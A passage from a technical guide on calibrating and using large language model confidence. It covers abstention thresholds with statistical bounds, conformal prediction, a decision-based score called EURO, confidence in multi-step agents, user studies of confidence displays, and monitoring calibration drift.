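A 20% error rate on 100 graded answers could be partly luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then picks the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target.

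Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% sure that at most 30% of accepted answers are wrong. For answers given with 0.95 confidence, the upper bound on the error rate is about 28%, so they meet the target. Including answers given with 0.80 confidence raises the bound to about 34%, so the hospital should accept only the first group. If the target were 25%, even the first group would fail, and the hospital would need a little over 200 graded answers with the same 20% error rate to meet it.

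Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The learn-then-test method passes a threshold only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that its error rate is too high, with a correction for the number of tests. Alternatively, the engineer can decide in advance to test from the strictest threshold to the loosest and stop at the first failure. This keeps the overall chance of a false pass at 5% without the correction.

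Standard conformal prediction instead guarantees that sets of possible answers contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating this rate as the accuracy of accepted answers. Suppose that on 100 questions a system produces 60 sets with a single answer, of which 10 are wrong, and 40 larger sets that all contain the right answer. The sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, but if the system answers only when its set has a single answer, 17% of the answers it gives are wrong.

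These guarantees assume that new questions resemble the graded ones. A threshold set on questions about common drugs comes with no guarantee for questions about rare ones. The bound also applies to the average over all subjects, not to each subject.

A system can also give a vaguer answer instead of abstaining. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme sample several answers, gather similar ones into progressively larger sets, and have a model write a claim that covers each set. They use learn-then-test to choose how vague the claim must be. For example, if the samples for the largest US city include Los Angeles and New York, the system can reply that the city is coastal. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a set of hard questions. The error measure doesn't penalise vagueness, however, so it can't show whether the answers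 were still useful.

### Scoring confidence by its decisions

Calibration error doesn't measure how good these decisions are. *The ACUTE Protocol* gives the example of a model that is right half the time. An estimator that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one separates them perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25, which is worse than that of an estimator that always gives 0.5.

The paper proposes a score called EURO. At threshold t, accepting a right answer earns 1 − t and rejecting a wrong one earns t. EURO divides the total by the most that anyone could earn with perfect knowledge of which answers are right. For the 200 answers at a threshold of 0.75:

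| Confidence used | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | EURO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 116 of 136 | 20 of 64 | 0.54 |
| Recalibrated | 80 of 136 | 44 of 64 | 0.65 |
| 0.68 for every answer | 0 of 136 | 64 of 64 | 0.59 |

The stated numbers score worse than the constant, which rejects everything. A EURO of 0.59 may seem good on its own, so a report should include the constant's score.

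The paper also averages EURO over all thresholds. For a model that is right half the time, this average equals one minus the Brier score, so it adds little to that older measure. EURO is more useful at the threshold that a system will use.

Probes on the middle layers scored an average of 0.82 on MMLU across six models, compared with 0.72 for raw token probability and 0.79 after recalibration by smoothing. The probes outperformed recalibration by more on calls to software tools (0.87 against 0.78), but only slightly on summaries of scientific papers (0.78 against 0.77).

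### Confidence in agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web, running code or sending messages. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Confidence in the current step is harder to define because a task may have several valid routes.

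Small risks add up over a long task. An agent that takes 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, has only a 36% chance of completing the task if it can't repair a failure. But when steps are dependent, multiplying the confidence in each one can give the wrong answer, even if each number is well calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an example with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. A confidence of 0.5 is right for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

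Guarantees weaken in a similar way. If a method limits the error rate to 1% at each step, the only general guarantee for 20 steps is that at most 20% of runs will contain an error.

An agent can also change its approach partway through, which makes its early confidence a poor predictor of the outcome. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of difficult research questions. At the halfway point, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. Stated confidence had an AUROC of about 0.60 at that point and 0.85 at the end. On one set of web searches, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, so their early confidence was often in an approach they later abandoned.

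Letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low therefore worked better than interrupting it to rethink. Accuracy was higher for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three sets of questions that Li and colleagues used for the comparison. Early confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, where confidence halfway through had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. Agents changed approach less often on these tasks, perhaps because their earlier commands had already altered the files they were working on.

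An agent can go from underconfident to overconfident during a run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports an experiment with 300 questions in which an agent's stated chance of success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Part of the reason is that the questions that take six steps are mostly hard. Runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 13% of the 15 runs that reached the six-step limit. A single recalibration map for all steps would average these opposite errors, so the correction should take the step number into account.

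*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) predicts an agent's success from the pattern of token probabilities over the whole run. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that this method usually beat a single recalibrated average of those probabilities, but methods that read the model's activations did best in all nine combinations of model and task.

When deciding whether to stop for help, an agent should consider how much the help would reduce its probability of failure, as well as the probability itself. Suppose two runs each have a 30% chance of failing, success earns 1 point and failure loses 3. If asking the user a question would cut the risk to 5% in one run, it would gain 0.25 × 4 = 1 point on average, before any deduction for asking. If the answer wouldn't change the risk in the other run, asking would gain nothing. The agent should also ask before any irreversible step, such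 as sending an email, even if its confidence would be more accurate later. It can wait longer before asking about a step that is easy to undo, such as opening a file.

### Showing confidence to people

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested experimentally how 5,151 American adults who used AI reacted to confidence displays. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or a blood-pressure drug. The screenshot showed a high or low confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or no indicator.

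On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 when the display showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Plain labels produced slightly more trust than percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference.

The experiment attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers, so the displays couldn't help participants tell them apart. The small effects therefore don't show that confidence displays are useless. It is also unsurprising that an indicator stops mattering once people know the answer. The experiment shows that a single exposure to a confidence display changes people's judgement only a little. It didn't test whether people learn to rely on an accurate display over weeks of use.

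The same team interviewed eight people and found that they understood confidence percentages differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer. Most preferred percentages to labels, but a percentage needs an explanation such as "about 80 of every 100 answers with this rating have been right". Confidence phrases need testing too, since Liu and Cohan found that models use them differently in different tasks.

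Explaining why a model is uncertain may not help by itself. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. Explanations of its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

Warren and colleagues found that trust fell more after high-confidence displays than after low-confidence ones once participants learned whether the answer was right. They suggest cautious displays may be preferable. But lowering every confidence score would make the scores inaccurate and lead people to ignore good answers. If errors have serious consequences, it is better to keep the scores calibrated and raise the threshold for acting on them.

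Neither experiment tested the effect of showing precision. For a single decision, the probability is enough, as it was for the two hospitals' £1 tickets. Someone who can gather more evidence, or who is setting a policy for thousands of answers, also needs to know the probability's precision. A short note such as "80%, based on 10 graded answers" would show both.

### Monitoring

Calibration can deteriorate when the model, its prompt, its documents or its users' questions change. For each question, the system should log:

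- the question, its subject and the evidence shown
- the answer, with its raw and corrected confidence
- the threshold and whether the system answered, abstained or asked for help
- the versions of the model, prompt, document collection and recalibration map
- the grade, if someone later checks the answer

The engineer should grade a random sample that includes answers the system withheld. Otherwise nobody will notice if the model improves and the threshold becomes too strict.

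A fixed set of questions helps separate changes in the model from changes in what users ask. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Some presented outdated information as current. The reference answers to a fixed set therefore need regular updates, or a chatbot that repeats an old answer will appear stable.

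The simplest check compares average confidence with accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that this signed gap needs far fewer cases than ECE. Suppose accuracy should be q but has changed to r. To detect the change with 80% probability, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the engineer needs about this many graded answers:

n = (1.96√(q(1 − q)) + 0.84√(r(1 − r)))² / (q − r)²

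| Fall in accuracy, starting from 80% | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,200 |
| 5 points | 530 |
| 10 points | 140 |
| 20 points | 36 |

In the example with k = 3, a 5-point fall in accuracy would eliminate the gain from the group with 80% accuracy, and detecting that fall reliably would take about 530 graded answers from the group. A threshold with a wider margin is easier to monitor. Each important subject also needs its own check.

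Repeating the test causes more false alarms. Weekly tests on separate samples, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of years if accuracy never changed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results. To watch for a fall from 80% to 70%, for example, the engineer starts a running score at 1. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875, and each wrong one by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. If accuracy is still 80%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If accuracy has fallen to 70%, the score reaches 20 after a little over 100 graded answers on average. It takes longer if the fall follows a long stable period, because the score will have dropped far below 1 by then.

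After an alarm, the engineer should look for the cause before refitting the map. A broken search tool or an outdated answer key needs repair, and a new map would only hide the fault. If AUROC has fallen, the system may need a different source of confidence. After a change of model or prompt, the engineer should grade a new sample without waiting for an alarm, then refit the map and reset the threshold. With only about 50 new grades, it is safer to adjust just the constant b in a Platt map and leave the slope a unchanged until more grades arrive.
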